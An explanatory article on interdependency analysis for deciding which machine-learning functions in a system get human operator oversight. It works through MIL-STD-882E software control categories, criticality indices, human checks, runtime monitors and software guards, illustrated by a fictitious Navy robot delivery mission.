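# Interdependency analysis for deciding which functions an AI system should hand to a human operator

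## What interdependency analysis is and where it came from

Interdependency analysis is a method for deciding, one function at a time, what an automated system should do by itself, what a person should do, and how each must be able to follow and influence the other's work. The analyst fills in a table with a row for each job the system has to get done and columns for who or what does it, who could help, and how. Roboticists at the Florida Institute for Human and Machine Cognition and Delft University of Technology devised the method in the early 2010s. They called it interdependence analysis and made it part of coactive design, their approach to building human-machine systems. Around 2021, researchers working on weapon safety for the US Navy adopted it for the narrower purpose of finding places where a human operator could watch or overrule a function that runs on machine learning.

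The Navy researchers Nagy, Sivapragasam and Edwards (2021) tried the method on an invented delivery mission in *Functional Hazard Analysis and Subsystem Hazard Analysis of Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning Functions*. The mission illustrates the kind of decision the method is for. The system consists of a mission planner, two identical pickup trucks and two identical robots. The planner chooses the robots and their routes. The trucks carry the robots part of the way, and the robots walk the rest, taking different routes if conditions require it. Each robot must hand one package to the same recipient at the same moment. The packages are hazardous and valuable. It may be raining, and the streets are full of people, some of whom look much like the recipient from the side and others of whom may try to steal a package. Delivery to the wrong person counts as a catastrophic mishap.

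Timing also affects safety. The recipient will not wait for a second package after taking the first, so a robot that arrives late may find someone else there.

The planner loads satellite-navigation waypoints in advance, and each robot follows them until it comes within a set range of the recipient. A switching function then gives control to a convolutional neural network, a kind of program that recognises patterns in images. The network uses colour and infrared images to steer the robot, avoid obstacles and identify the recipient. Its developers have many synthetic images of the recipient's profile for training, but only some real ones. The rain and buildings in the backgrounds are also synthetic. Another network adjusts the robots' speed and direction so that they arrive together. The programme is fictitious, but Nagy, Sivapragasam and Edwards modelled its architecture and code on research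 under way at several naval commands.

Suppose the network on one robot reports a match. The designers could let the robot hand over the package based on that report, or have a user at a screen check the camera picture and confirm the match first. If they choose the user, they also need to know whether the picture arrives early enough to be useful, whether the user knows what the robot will do if no answer comes, and whether any command can still stop the arms once they have begun to extend. The designers face the same choice for the route, the obstacles, the timing and the walking.

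Here, a function is a job that the system has to do, such as identifying the recipient, and its performer is the person or machine component that does it. Machine learning makes software by fitting a model to example data, whereas in ordinary programming people write the rules. *Interdependence Analysis for Artificial Intelligence System Safety* (Nagy and Miller, 2021) explains why this difference matters for weapons. A model that is right 90 percent of the time is good enough for recommending shoes, but that accuracy is alarming when the model has to tell a missile launcher from a church steeple or a hospital tower. The model's mathematics is also usually too complex for anyone to work out how it reached its answer.

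### Earlier ways of dividing the work

Function allocation is the decision about which tasks go to people and which to machines. De Winter and Dodou (2011), in *Why the Fitts list has persisted throughout the history of function allocation*, trace research on it to a 1951 report on air navigation and traffic control. The report, edited by the psychologist Paul Fitts, lists eleven abilities. People seemed better than the machines of the day at six of them: detecting faint sights and sounds, perceiving patterns, improvising, recalling relevant facts from long-term memory, reasoning inductively and exercising judgment. Machines seemed better at the other five: responding quickly and forcefully to control signals, repeating routine tasks, holding information briefly and then erasing it, reasoning deductively and computing, and doing many things at once.

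Taken literally, the list implies that each function should go to whichever side, human or machine, does it better. By the 1951 entries, a person would identify the recipient and a machine would keep the two robots synchronized. Fitts and his co-authors were more cautious, warning that nobody could foresee what machines would later be built to do. Identifying the recipient depends on pattern recognition, which the delivery robots' designers want to automate.

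Sheridan and Verplank (1978) introduced a finer-grained scheme in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, a review of the demands that remotely operated underwater vehicles place on their operators. Their original table of automation levels ran to three pages. Most later writers use a condensed version, which Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues (2011) reproduce in *Beyond Cooperative Robotics*. At level 1 the computer offers no help. It lists all the options at level 2, narrows them to a few at level 3 and suggests one at level 4. At level 5 it carries out its suggestion if the person approves, and at level 6 it gives the person a limited time to veto before it acts. From level 7 the computer acts without asking. It always reports afterwards at level 7, only on request at level 8, and only if it decides to at level 9. At level 10 it ignores the person.

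In the delivery, a robot at level 5 holds on to the package until the user confirms the match, while a robot at level 6 hands it over unless the user objects in time. If the user is looking at the other robot and does neither, the package stays with the robot at level 5 but is handed over at level 6.

### Coactive design

Researchers have argued over both schemes for decades, and the group behind coactive design was among the critics. *The fundamental principle of coactive design* (Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues, 2011) starts from the premise that interdependence among participants in a shared activity is a critical factor in designing a system of people and software agents. The group took much of its idea of joint activity from the linguist Herbert Clark, who studied situations in which what each party does depends on what the other does, over a series of actions. It also drew on Terrence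 Fong's robot-control system, in which a robot unsure about an obstacle could ask its operator whether it could drive through, and would decide for itself if no answer came.

An early version of the analysis appears in *Beyond Cooperative Robotics*. Johnson and colleagues took a decision from the middle of the ten-level scale and listed, for each step, what the person and the computer needed from each other. To approve an action, the person needs the proposed action, the reasoning behind it and the computer's level of confidence. To start the action, the computer needs the approval and any constraints on what it may do. This layout shows the side effects of automating a step. If designers let the computer go straight from listing options to selecting one, they save the person a request. But the person can no longer see the options or steer the choice, and the number of the automation level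 doesn't reflect either loss.

The full method followed three years later in *Coactive Design* (Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues, 2014), which defines interdependence as a set of complementary relationships that parties rely on to manage dependencies in joint activity. Some of these relationships are required and others are merely useful. The paper shows how they grow with the example of a blind person who depends on a guide dog for navigation. Once the dog is leading, the person also needs a way to control where it goes. Similarly, adding an operator to a machine covers one weakness but creates new requirements, such as a display, a warning and enough time to respond.

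Johnson and colleagues put the analysis first in a design cycle. Designers identify the possible relationships, select and build mechanisms to support some of them, and then check how each new mechanism has affected the rest of the system. They often have to repeat the cycle.

The table serves the identification stage. On the left, the analyst breaks the activity into tasks and subtasks and lists the knowledge, skills, abilities and resources, together called capacities, needed to do each one competently alone. The columns to the right are grouped into sets, one for each way of arranging the team. Each set lists a performer first, then the supporting team members, who may be people or machine components. The analyst grades both with colours and then works out what observability, predictability and directability the chosen arrangement requires. *What Makes a Great Co-Worker in an AI-Native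 Workplace?* (2026) explains these three terms as people's need to see what a machine is doing, predict what it will do next and steer it. In the 2014 version, the machine may also need to observe, predict or direct the person.

Roboticists still use the approach. *A System for Fast, Resilient, and Adaptable Loco-Manipulation Behaviors on Humanoid Robots* (2026) cites coactive design as the direct motivation for the screens on which expert operators write and supervise a robot's behaviours. In *Incorporating a ‘ladder of trust’ into dynamic Allocation of Function*, Baber, Waterson and colleagues (2024) adapted the table by turning its colours into numbers in a simulation of four software agents exploring a maze.

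### The Navy's adaptation

The Naval Ordnance Safety and Security Activity, the Navy body that certifies weapons as safe, paid for a two-year project on machine learning in safety-critical functions, and the delivery robots were its test case. Bruce Nagy, a research engineer at the Naval Air Warfare Center Weapons Division in China Lake, California, worked with Scot Miller, a retired Navy captain at the Naval Postgraduate School, to bring in the table from robotics. *Using Interdependence Analysis for Artificial Intelligence (AI) System Safety*, Miller and Nagy's slides for a 2021 symposium, introduces the method with the words "Out of left field".

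Nagy and Miller wanted interdependency analysis because critical functions require code review, and it is not practical to review a machine-learning function's code in any useful way. Under the military safety standard's grades of software control, however, a function is less critical if it has less autonomy. Nagy and Miller use "autonomy" to mean operating without human intervention, regardless of how capable the machine is. A highly skilled robot with an attentive user who can stop it therefore has less autonomy than a clumsy one that nobody watches.

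Nagy and Miller changed the table. The performer column names the particular robot component at work, such as the computer-vision module, so that a safety evaluator can see where the system uses machine learning, and the supporting column names a human. They consider only one arrangement of the team, in which the robot performs and a person supports, while Johnson and colleagues compare several. They add questions about how machine learning fails, and they suggest that the Navy consider requiring such an analysis before it certifies a system. Their account of the mission is looser than the original, with one truck and "one or two recipients". It also includes a capable operator screen whose designer already knew the method, and they caution evaluators not to expect that of real submissions.

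A year later Nagy turned the idea into advice for people who write contracts. Nagy (2022), in *Tips for CDRLs/Requirements when Acquiring/Developing AI-Enabled Systems*, proposes that developers deliver an AI development plan, and that one part of it answer whether a human operator or some other control could be put into the loop to reduce autonomy. He recommends interdependency analysis, now under that name, as one way to find out, and gives six things that it should contain. The delivery mission supplies an example of each:

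1. The analysis identifies the AI-enabled functions, those whose behaviour comes from a model built on sampled or approximated data, at the level of subsystems. "The robot" is too coarse an entry; the network that recognises the recipient is about right.
2. It identifies the performers involved in each function, both machine and human. For recognition these are the image network and the user at the screen.
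3. It states the means of interaction, that is, how the design secures observability, predictability and directability between them. On the delivery mission this is mostly the user's screen, with its view of the robot's position and state, its display of the planned route and its approval buttons.
4. It describes the multiple paths through the function, where there are any. If the network cannot settle on a match, a user may be able to identify the recipient from the picture. A function with a single path has a single point of failure.
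5. It describes how to obtain metrics that support the decision to reduce autonomy. A suitable one might be how often users reject a false match in rehearsals.
6. It includes a failure walk-through, which covers the ways the machine-learning parts can fail. The analyst might follow a false match on a lookalike in the rain, step by step, to see who could notice it and stop the handover in time.

Nagy gives each item a single line and sets no thresholds, so a contractor could satisfy the list with a thorough study or a thin one. The advice is also not Navy policy, according to the proceedings in which it appears. The fifth item is important because Nagy calls the method an objective review, but he and Miller had conceded a year earlier that the colour grades are subjective. Without measurements, a claim that a user reduces the risk rests on the analyst's opinion of the user.

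### Two questions put to one table

Johnson and colleagues want to know how people and machines can support each other so that the team does the job better. Their analysis may lead to more human involvement, less, or a machine that helps the person. The Navy researchers want to know where human involvement could make a machine-learning function less critical, so they consider only adding it. Nagy's 2022 definition includes both aims, the best division of work and a route to less autonomy, as if the best division always meant less autonomy.

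A coactive designer and a Navy evaluator can draw different conclusions from the same row of the analysis. In the delivery mission, a deep neural network controls the mechanics of walking, and a distant user could probably do little about a robot that has started to slip on a wet kerb. It is useful for the designer to learn that nobody can help here, because the money should then go into making the robot walk reliably on its own. For the evaluator, the function remains autonomous, and if a fall could lead to a catastrophe, it still needs the code review that the analysis was meant to avoid.

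## Why reducing autonomy lowers the burden of safety evidence

The code review that Nagy and Miller want to avoid comes from a military standard, the Department of Defense's *System Safety* (2012), usually called MIL-STD-882E. Defence equipment programmes follow it to find hazards and decide what to do about them. For most hazards, engineers combine the severity and likelihood of a mishap into a risk level. This works poorly for software because most software has a single application, so there is no history of failures from which to estimate a rate. Engineers therefore grade each software function by the severity of the possible mishap and by how much control the function has over the hardware. The grade determines how much analysis and testing they must do.

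### The control categories and the matrix

A function's software control category combines its autonomy, its authority over hardware and the system's tolerance of faults. Some of the conditions mention a "control entity". The standard has no definition of that term, and nothing in it restricts the term to people. The five categories run from most control to least:

1. Autonomous. The software controls potentially safety-significant hardware, and no control entity has a predetermined, safe way to detect a problem and step in before the mishap or hazard occurs. This includes complex functions with several subsystems and interfaces, parallel processors that interact, and tasks where time is critical.
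2. Semi-autonomous. The software controls potentially safety-significant hardware but leaves time for independent safety mechanisms to detect a problem and intervene in a predetermined way. The category also covers software that displays safety-significant information to an operator, who must immediately take a predetermined action. A fault or delay in the display would let the mishap happen, and the operator has no time to spare.
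3. Redundant fault tolerant. The software issues commands to safety-significant hardware, but a control entity has to complete each command. Alternatively, the software produces safety-critical information for critical decisions. Either way, the system must have redundant, independent fault-tolerant mechanisms for every defined hazardous condition. Where the software issues commands, there must also be more than one source of safety-significant information, and the protective functions must be able to respond in time.
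4. Influential. The software produces safety-related information that an operator uses in making decisions, but the operator doesn't have to act to avoid a mishap.
5. No safety impact. The software has no authority over safety-significant hardware, and it neither provides nor carries safety-significant or time-sensitive data.

The grade also depends on severity. A mishap is catastrophic if it could kill or permanently and totally disable someone, do significant and irreversible damage to the environment, or cost at least $10 million. It is critical if it could leave someone with a permanent partial disability, put three or more people in hospital, do significant but reversible environmental damage, or cost between $1 million and $10 million. It is marginal if it could make someone miss at least a day of work, do moderate and reversible environmental damage, or cost between $100,000 and $1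 million. Anything less severe is negligible.

The matrix gives a software criticality index for each combination:

| Control category | Catastrophic | Critical | Marginal | Negligible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 Autonomous | 1 | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| 2 Semi-autonomous | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| 3 Redundant fault tolerant | 2 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| 4 Influential | 3 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| 5 No safety impact | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

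Each index has a level of rigor, which is the minimum set of tasks for the function:

| Index | Analysis | Testing | Risk on record if the tasks are unfinished |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Requirements, architecture, design and code | In-depth, specific to safety | High |
| 2 | Requirements, architecture and design | In-depth, specific to safety | Serious |
| 3 | Requirements and architecture | In-depth, specific to safety | Medium |
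| 4 | None | Specific to safety | Low |
| 5 | None | None | Not a safety matter |

For detailed instructions, engineers can turn to the Joint Services Software Safety Authorities' *Software System Safety Implementation Process and Tasks Supporting MIL-STD-882E* (2018).

A programme that leaves tasks unfinished must record the risk in the last column. Its manager then decides whether to pay for the missing work or to prepare a formal risk assessment so that the responsible authority can accept the risk. A programme can therefore field an Index 1 function whose code nobody has analysed, but only if that authority accepts a high risk and a user representative agrees.

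### The rules in 2026

The edition in force is the Air Force's *Standard Practice System Safety* (2023), which is MIL-STD-882E with amendments called Change 1. The categories, matrix and tasks above come from the 2012 text. Two Pentagon officials, DeLuca and Vega (2024), said in their presentation *MIL-STD-882E* that Change 1 carried out the first actions in a Pentagon plan to reduce civilian harm. They also reported that a technical group had found 62 gaps in the standard. They said a revision would come out in stages, as MIL-STD-882F and then 882G, though the Pentagon could instead adopt a standard from outside government. The Air Force (2026) still cited 882E in local safety rules dated 1 May.

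At a 2023 National Defense Industrial Association conference, a speaker noted that 882E had no guidance on artificial intelligence or machine learning. Evaluators therefore have to apply its general categories to trained models. Nagy and Sivapragasam see no difficulty in doing so, because a function's severity and control category are the same whether or not it uses machine learning. They think the difficulties start with the tasks.

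*Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, 2023) sets out US policy on the development and use of autonomous and semi-autonomous functions in weapons. The safety standard, a separate document, also uses "autonomous" and "semi-autonomous" as names for control categories, but with its own technical conditions. A weapon's label under the directive therefore doesn't determine the control category of a function inside it.

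When the Congressional Research Service (2026) described the policy in March, the latest edition of the directive was from January 2023. On 5 June, a presidential memorandum, NSPM-11, gave the secretary of defense 90 days to update the directive and ordered yearly reviews after that, according to *Defining Autonomy*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies. Constantin (2026) reported in *Trump signs memo putting 'most advanced AI' into military hands* that the memorandum also speeds up the military's adoption of AI. The 90 days ended on 3 September, so anyone writing a contract now should check which edition applies. The definitions are a likely target for change. In *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, Tan (2026) complained in July that nobody could agree on what "autonomous weapons" means.

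Guidance on buying AI is scattered. In *Is US Defense Acquisition Ready to Acquire AI-Enabled Capabilities?*, Lugo and Davis (2026) took a hypothetical AI programme through the planning stage of the Pentagon's main route for acquiring software and compared it with a conventional software programme. The core instructions worked reasonably well for delivering software in increments and for testing AI. But the controls on human oversight were in supplementary documents, which each programme office had to interpret for itself. Guidance on tracing models and on when to retrain them was weak or missing. These findings give some support to Nagy's advice to put interdependency analysis into contracts. The analysis isn't among the tasks in MIL-STD-882E, so a developer can meet the standard without doing one.

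### The argument for a human check

Set out step by step, the argument of Nagy and Miller has four premises and a conclusion:

1. A programme must analyse the code of its most critical software functions.
2. Nobody can usefully analyse a trained model in that way.
3. How critical a function is depends partly on its autonomy.
4. Giving a person a check on the function reduces its autonomy.
5. Therefore, a programme that adds a human check no longer has to analyse the model's code.

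Code analysis is required only at index 1, and a programme can skip it by accepting a high risk. This matters to the Navy's case because, without a human check, a model may go into service with a signed acceptance of that risk instead of the analysis.

The claim about trained models is largely right. For index 1, Nagy and Sivapragasam expect tests such as modified condition/decision coverage, in which testers show that each condition in a decision can change the outcome by itself. Suppose ordinary code releases the package only if the robot is in the delivery area, the recipient has entered the right code and nobody has pressed stop. Four tests are enough. In one, all three conditions hold and the robot releases the package. In each of the others, a different condition fails and the robot should keep the package. If the robot releases it anyway, a programmer can find the faulty line.

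The image network's code mostly multiplies and adds numbers, and no single line decides whether a face belongs to the recipient. Processing one photograph runs nearly all of the code, so testers could cover almost every line with one picture without learning how the network handles lookalikes in the rain. They also cannot test every possible picture, because even a grey image of 100 by 100 pixels, with 256 shades for each pixel, has 256^10,000 possible versions.

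However, the same difficulty affects tasks other than code analysis. In *Understanding, Assessing, and Mitigating Safety Risks in Artificial Intelligence Systems*, a report for the Navy's aviation developers, Kroll and Berzins (2022) point out that verification means comparing a program with a specification of what it should do. Developers of a trained model instead choose data and a training objective, which leave the specification implicit, so they may have no explicit statement of the right behaviour to compare the model with. Yet programmes must analyse requirements at index 1, 2 and 3. Design analysis, which index 2 retains, is also difficult. Nagy and Sivapragasam list as an open question what it means to analyse the architecture, design or code of a neural network that its developers only partly understand.

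So moving from index 1 to index 2 removes one of several tasks poorly suited to trained models. Under the other headings, engineers can still usefully analyse the ordinary software around the network and examine how developers collected the training data. Nagy and Sivapragasam suggest asking, for example, whether a corrupted message or database query would give the model inputs unlike any in its training data, and whether developers could find enough realistic examples of such corruption to train on.

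Criticality depends on autonomy, as the third premise says, but also on severity, and reducing severity is sometimes the better option. Suppose the designers put the robots' hazardous cargo in a container that only the recipient can open and that nobody can force open. A stranger who received it would not be harmed, and the mishap would be the loss of the package. If the package were worth $500,000, the mishap would be marginal, and the recognition function would drop from index 1 to index 3 even with nobody watching the robot, which is more than a human check could achieve here.

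### What a monitor changes

The fourth premise is true as far as it goes. A person who can stop the robot does make it less autonomous. The trouble is that a reduction in autonomy doesn't always change the index. Applied to the recognition of the recipient, with a catastrophic mishap in view, the conditions give roughly these results:

| Design of the handover | Category | Index | Code analysis |
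|---|---|---|---|
| The robot hands over when the network reports a match, and nobody can intervene in time | 1 | 1 | Yes |
| The user watches and has time to stop the arms | 2 | 1 | Yes |
| The user must approve each handover, using the same camera picture as the network | 2 | 1 | Yes |
| The user must approve each handover, and independent mechanisms guard against each hazardous condition | 3 | 2 | No |

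Engineers call a user who watches and can press stop a "human on the loop". If that user has enough time to act, the function moves from category 1 to category 2. For a catastrophic hazard, both categories give index 1, so the programme still has to analyse the code. If the camera picture arrives too late for the user to react, the function stays in category 1.

Requiring approval is better, because category 3 calls for a control entity to complete the command. On Sheridan and Verplank's scale, it moves the robot from a veto at level 6 to approval at level 5. But approval alone isn't sufficient, because category 3 also requires redundant, independent protection against each hazardous condition and more than one source of safety-significant information. A user who sees only the robot's camera feed relies on the same source as the network, so rain on the lens could mislead both. The designers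 would need another source, such as a second camera on a nearby truck or a code that the recipient enters, along with a lock that keeps the package in place if any part of the system fails. A safety board might read some of these conditions more leniently, but the words "redundant" and "independent" limit how far it could go.

A move from category 1 to category 2 changes the index in only one of the matrix's four columns, critical mishaps, where it goes from 1 to the less demanding 2. If the worst result of a wrong delivery were a serious but partial disability, a user who only watched and could intervene in time would remove the requirement for code analysis. The index never requires code analysis for marginal or negligible mishaps, so having a user at the screen does not reduce that work.

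Nagy and Sivapragasam say that category 3 is the safest possible category, and should be the goal, for software that controls safety-significant hardware or supplies safety-critical information when the hazard is catastrophic. The matrix has a cell for category 4 and catastrophic hazards, which gives index 3, but category 4 covers only "safety-related" information, a term the standard uses only for marginal and negligible consequences. Calling the network's report advice to the user therefore wouldn't move the function into category 4.

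Nagy and Miller are less precise. For the recognition function, they write that a human on the loop, checking the identity as the robot sees it, reduces autonomy, but they don't assign a control category before or after. If "on the loop" means only that the user watches, the robot ends up in category 2 and the index stays at 1. If the user has to approve the delivery, the design might reach category 3, though they don't mention the independent mechanisms it would need. Anyone who uses their table for a catastrophic hazard should add a column for the category and list the conditions the design meets, because "reduces autonomy" by itself doesn't show that the programme can skip anything.

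### Less risk or less evidence

If the designers do reach category 3, the programme has fewer tasks to complete, but this doesn't show that a wrong delivery has become less likely. The Department of Defense states that the criticality matrix "is not an assessment of risk". It assesses risk with a separate matrix, which combines severity with probability. A catastrophic mishap that is likely to happen at some time in the life of the equipment is a high risk. The level falls to serious if the mishap is unlikely but possible, and to medium if it is improbable, which generally means a probability of less than one in a million.

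A change of control category affects those levels only if the new check stops mistakes. Two users might have the same screen, but one studies every picture and the other always presses "approve". An engineer working from the design would put both users' robots in the same category. The second user catches no mistakes, so if the other mechanisms miss a false match, the stranger still gets the package.

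Dropping a task can also leave engineers knowing less about the hazard. In the steps that NDIA slides list for the standard, engineers use the results of completed tasks to reassess the hazard's risk. If they skip a code analysis that would have revealed a fault, the user may have to catch the problem in the street, when a programmer could have removed it beforehand.

The Navy researchers Nagy and Sivapragasam reasonably reply that, until somebody develops analysis techniques that suit machine learning, the most effective way to raise confidence is to make the AI software less significant for safety. On this view, the programme loses very little, because code analysis of a neural network wouldn't have revealed much, and it gains a mechanism that can interrupt a mishap. Nagy and Miller also call final approval authority "meaningless" if the user lacks confidence in how the algorithm handles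 real-world problems. They want screens that show, for instance, how it has filled in missing data. They acknowledge that the method does not completely solve the problem of evaluating machine learning in weapons.

This reply is a good argument against fielding the same network with no check, but it doesn't establish how much the check helps. Kroll and Berzins warn that people who supervise automation are often ineffective. They lose track of which mode the system is in, come to depend on it, grow tired of alarms and lose skills they no longer practise. Kroll and Berzins think designers can manage these problems, but only if they know how the problems arise in the particular kind of system.

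An analogy from the Navy side supports the same conclusion. The symposium slides *Functional Hazard Analysis (FHA) and Subsystem Hazard Analysis (SSHA)* (Nagy, Sivapragasam and Edwards, 2021) compare a trained model to a trained person, because each can be expected to succeed only most of the time. If so, adding a user to the robot adds another component with an error rate, and the programme needs to find out that rate.

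The Department of Defense standard requires programmes to validate every measure they select to reduce risk, whether by analysis, testing, demonstration or inspection. A programme that relies on the user therefore no longer has to analyse the network's code, but it must show that a user stops wrong deliveries with the screen and time provided. This exchange is still attractive, because researchers know how to run that kind of trial, whereas nobody knows how to learn much from a line-by-line review of a neural network. It is a bad exchange if the programme takes the lower index and never runs the trial.

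### Other evidence, and guards made of ordinary software

Nagy and Sivapragasam accept alternatives to a human operator. They want developers to consider first whether ordinary code could do the job, perhaps by dividing the cases into groups with simple rules for each. If the function needs machine learning, developers should document whether a human or conventional hardware or software could provide "checks and balances". If none of these can, they should record the model's expected success rate, the sources of its training data, whether there is enough of that data and whether outsiders will review it.

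Testers can measure a trained model's success rate by showing it thousands of labelled pictures and counting its mistakes, whereas failures of ordinary software are hard to express as a rate. But to be 95 percent confident that wrong deliveries occur less than once in a million, testers would need about three million independent trials with no wrong deliveries. The trials would also have to resemble real deliveries. Kroll and Berzins caution that models do worse in the field than in the laboratory, because no data set covers everything that can happen in an open environment, and that performance can decline further as conditions change. For the delivery network, a good score on more synthetic pictures would be weak evidence of how it would perform on a wet street.

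A runtime monitor checks the model while it runs. It could make the robot keep the package if the picture is too dark, or if the colour and infrared images show the person in different places. Simple checks like these can be ordinary code. Deciding whether a picture is unlike anything in the training data usually takes another statistical model, which also makes mistakes.

Developers can bring such evidence together in an assurance case, a structured argument that links a safety claim to the tests and analyses behind it. Kroll and Berzins described assurance cases for AI as ad hoc in 2022. Under MIL-STD-882E, a good assurance case alone doesn't replace the code analysis at index 1. Unless the military service approves a tailored alternative to the standard's matrix, the programme would still have to record a high risk.

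A conventional software guard may help the delivery robots more than any of these. It is a short, ordinary program between the network and the hardware that passes on a command only when certain fixed conditions hold. The release code described earlier, with its three conditions, is an example. The network can still steer the robot and pick out the recipient, but it can't release the package by itself. Kroll and Berzins describe a related technique that sets bounds within which any behaviour the model has learned will be safe, though they warn that the assumptions behind the bounds can be hard to validate.

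Code analysis is still required with the guard in place. The standard counts an item as safety-critical if a programme uses it to mitigate a potentially catastrophic hazard, so the guard could well be index 1 itself. But the analysis now covers a few dozen lines that engineers can read and test with the four cases above. The guard can also provide some of the independent protection that a user's approval lacks, which makes category 3 a more realistic aim for the network.

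The standard's ranking favours this approach over reliance on a person. Programmes should eliminate a hazard if they can, and otherwise change the design to make it less severe or less likely, as with the locked container. Engineered features such as guards come next, followed by warning devices, and then procedures and training. A user at a screen depends mostly on the last two categories. Nagy and Miller say that proper training can deal with errors a user might introduce. The Department of Defense advises programmes not to rely on procedures and training alone for catastrophic or critical hazards, and doesn't count any amount of training as eliminating one.

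The Navy's version of the interdependency table makes guards easy to miss because its supporting column, unlike the original table's, allows only humans. An analyst working on the recognition row could list the guard beside the user and ask the same questions about both, including what each can detect and whether it can act in time.

Guards can enforce only conditions that a programmer can write down. The release code tests only whether somebody has the right number, so a thief who has stolen it will get the package and a recipient who has forgotten it won't. A guard also needs a safe fallback for when it blocks a command. At the handover the robot can keep hold of the package, but a guard that halts the robot halfway across a busy road may cause the accident it was meant to prevent.

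## Identifying the functions that depend on AI

An analyst has to know which functions depend on a trained model before deciding where to add a user or a guard. A broad description such as "the robot navigates" can hide this. In the delivery system that Nagy and Sivapragasam describe, navigation is split among a satellite-positioning routine, a switching function and the image network.

If navigation has only one row in the table, an evaluator may overlook the network or scrutinize the waypoint code more than necessary. Separate rows also show that obstacle avoidance passes from the waypoint code to the network partway through. A user who has watched the robot step around pedestrians on the main road can't assume that it will behave the same way near the recipient.

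### From the mission to its parts

Nagy and Miller break the mission into tasks, subtasks and 15 numbered capacities, and name the component that provides nearly every one. Part of their table looks like this:

| Task | Subtask | Capacity | Component |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mission planning | Map obstacles | Look up the legs of the route and their obstacles | Data loader |
| Mission planning | Characterise the legs | Estimate probabilities and missing data | Random forest and databases |
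| Mission planning | Select robots and routes | Find the combination most likely to succeed | None named |
| Robot navigation | Navigate | Look up the planned waypoints | Main navigation controller |
| Delivery | Identify the customer | Recognise the customer in camera images | Image database and computer vision |

The task name "mission planning" does not show that the planner contains a random forest. A random forest is a machine-learning method that combines the predictions of many decision trees, each fitted to a different selection of the data.

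An analyst can stop splitting when each row has one component doing one job. Splitting a neural network into its layers would be pointless because nobody could use the output of a single layer. But one component may need several rows if it does several jobs. The image network recognises the recipient, steers and avoids obstacles, and a user who has time to confirm a face may not have time to steer around a running child.

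By that standard the published table is incomplete. Its only row for the image network covers recognition. It has no row for the deep neural network that controls the robot's movements, including releasing the package from its travelling position and extending the arms. The row for timing lists satellite receivers, although Nagy and Sivapragasam assign timing to a network trained by reinforcement learning (trial and error with rewards). Nagy and Miller say they skipped many functions that had no bearing on AI safety, but these are learned functions, and extending the arms to the wrong person is part of the catastrophic mishap.

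The project's lists of algorithms don't match either. Nagy (2021), in *Increasing Confidence in Machine Learned (ML) Functional Behavior*, gives a total of seven but names eight, five for the planner and three for the robots. Two of the planner's five are missing from Nagy and Sivapragasam's account. These discrepancies matter little in a research project where some algorithms existed only as designs, but in a real programme the evaluator should tie the inventory to a particular version of the software.

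### The AI Type test

People disagree about what counts as AI, so Nagy and Sivapragasam replace the question with a test of how developers built the function. They call a function an "AI Type" if it meets at least one of two criteria:

1. Its developers used data approximations, such as simulation results or synthetic images, instead of an equation that accurately represents the physics.
2. Its developers used data samples that make up only part of the population.

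Each criterion is worth one point, and a score of 1 or 2 makes the function an AI Type. A function that scores 2 isn't necessarily riskier than one that scores 1, because the score is only a threshold. The grader can judge the first criterion by asking whether another developer might produce different statistics under the same conditions. For the second, the grader compares the size of the training set with that of the whole population.

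Applied to the delivery system, the criteria give roughly these scores:

| Component | Job | Approximations | Samples | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Satellite-positioning routine | Follows waypoints | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Switching function | Starts the image network at a set range | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Naive Bayes and logistic regression, two statistical classifiers | Choose a table of simulation results for the planner | 1 | 1 | 2 |
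| Random forest | Estimates data missing from those tables | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Minimax and the non-linear optimiser | Plan for the worst case and choose robots and routes | 0 or 1 | 0 | 0 or 1 |
| Image network | Recognises the recipient and steers | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Walking and timing networks | Move the robots and synchronise them | 1 if trained in simulation | 1 | 1 or 2 |

The planner's classifiers, for example, learn from 15,000 simulated examples, each with 17 attributes. Even if every attribute had only two possible values, there would be 2^17, or 131,072, combinations, and the examples could cover less than 12 percent of them.

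The test comes after the ordinary hazard analysis, which Nagy and Sivapragasam think works well for judging how serious a function's failure would be. Chambers (2025), in slides for Britain's Health and Safety Executive, is more critical of established methods, arguing that techniques designed for deterministic systems miss risks such as dependence on training data. The two views are compatible, because an engineer looking for the cause of a failure learns from the test that there is training data to inspect.

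### Whether the function needs AI, and how much autonomy

Once a function qualifies, its developers name the specific algorithm. If it is a neural network with three or more layers, they also state whether they have enough training data and, if not, whether they considered older methods that need less data. Then they explain why ordinary code would not be enough.

That explanation could be difficult for the timing network. Suppose one robot has 300 metres left and walks at 1.2 metres per second, so it needs 250 seconds. The other has 240 metres left, so it should walk at 0.96 metres per second to arrive at the same time. A short program could repeat this calculation every second as obstacles delay one robot or the other. A learned controller might anticipate delays better, but the developers should have to demonstrate that. Recognition is different because nobody can write simple rules that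 pick out one person's face in the rain.

In the 2022 contract advice, Nagy also asks the developers to explain why the function needs its chosen level of autonomy "and not a lower level". A designer who wants to leave the user out therefore has to justify that choice. For recognition, a designer who argues that a user would slow the handover would also need evidence that the recipient won't wait.

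Nagy's slides on the same advice list 14 tasks, and the first three are the AI Type test, the case for AI and the case for autonomy. The slides set five levels of confidence, each with its own selection of tasks, and every level includes these three, even the one labelled "minimally confident". They take little effort, since a programme can do them on paper before anyone trains a model.

### Hard cases

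Suppose the robot only ever carries four standard loads. Engineers measure its stopping distance as 1.0 metres with no load, 1.1 with 10 kilograms, 1.4 with 20 and 2.1 with 30. The best-fitting straight line gives 1.94 metres for the heaviest load, which is 16 centimetres too short. A table of the four measurements would be right every time. Nagy and Sivapragasam use this kind of case to explain their second criterion, that a function isn't an AI Type if the training set is the entire population. Ordinary code can handle such a function.

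The line could still score a point for approximation because it doesn't match the measurements it was meant to summarise. The population may also be larger than it looks, since four measurements on dry pavement don't cover every case if the robot takes longer to stop on wet pavement.

Nagy and Miller treat rules that programmers write from expert knowledge, such as a hand-written decision tree, as ordinary software and don't count them as AI. Nagy's 2022 advice suggests counting them, because experts normally supply only some of the possible combinations of inputs and outputs. A tree with ten yes-or-no inputs has 1,024 input combinations, and a panel of experts might discuss only 50.

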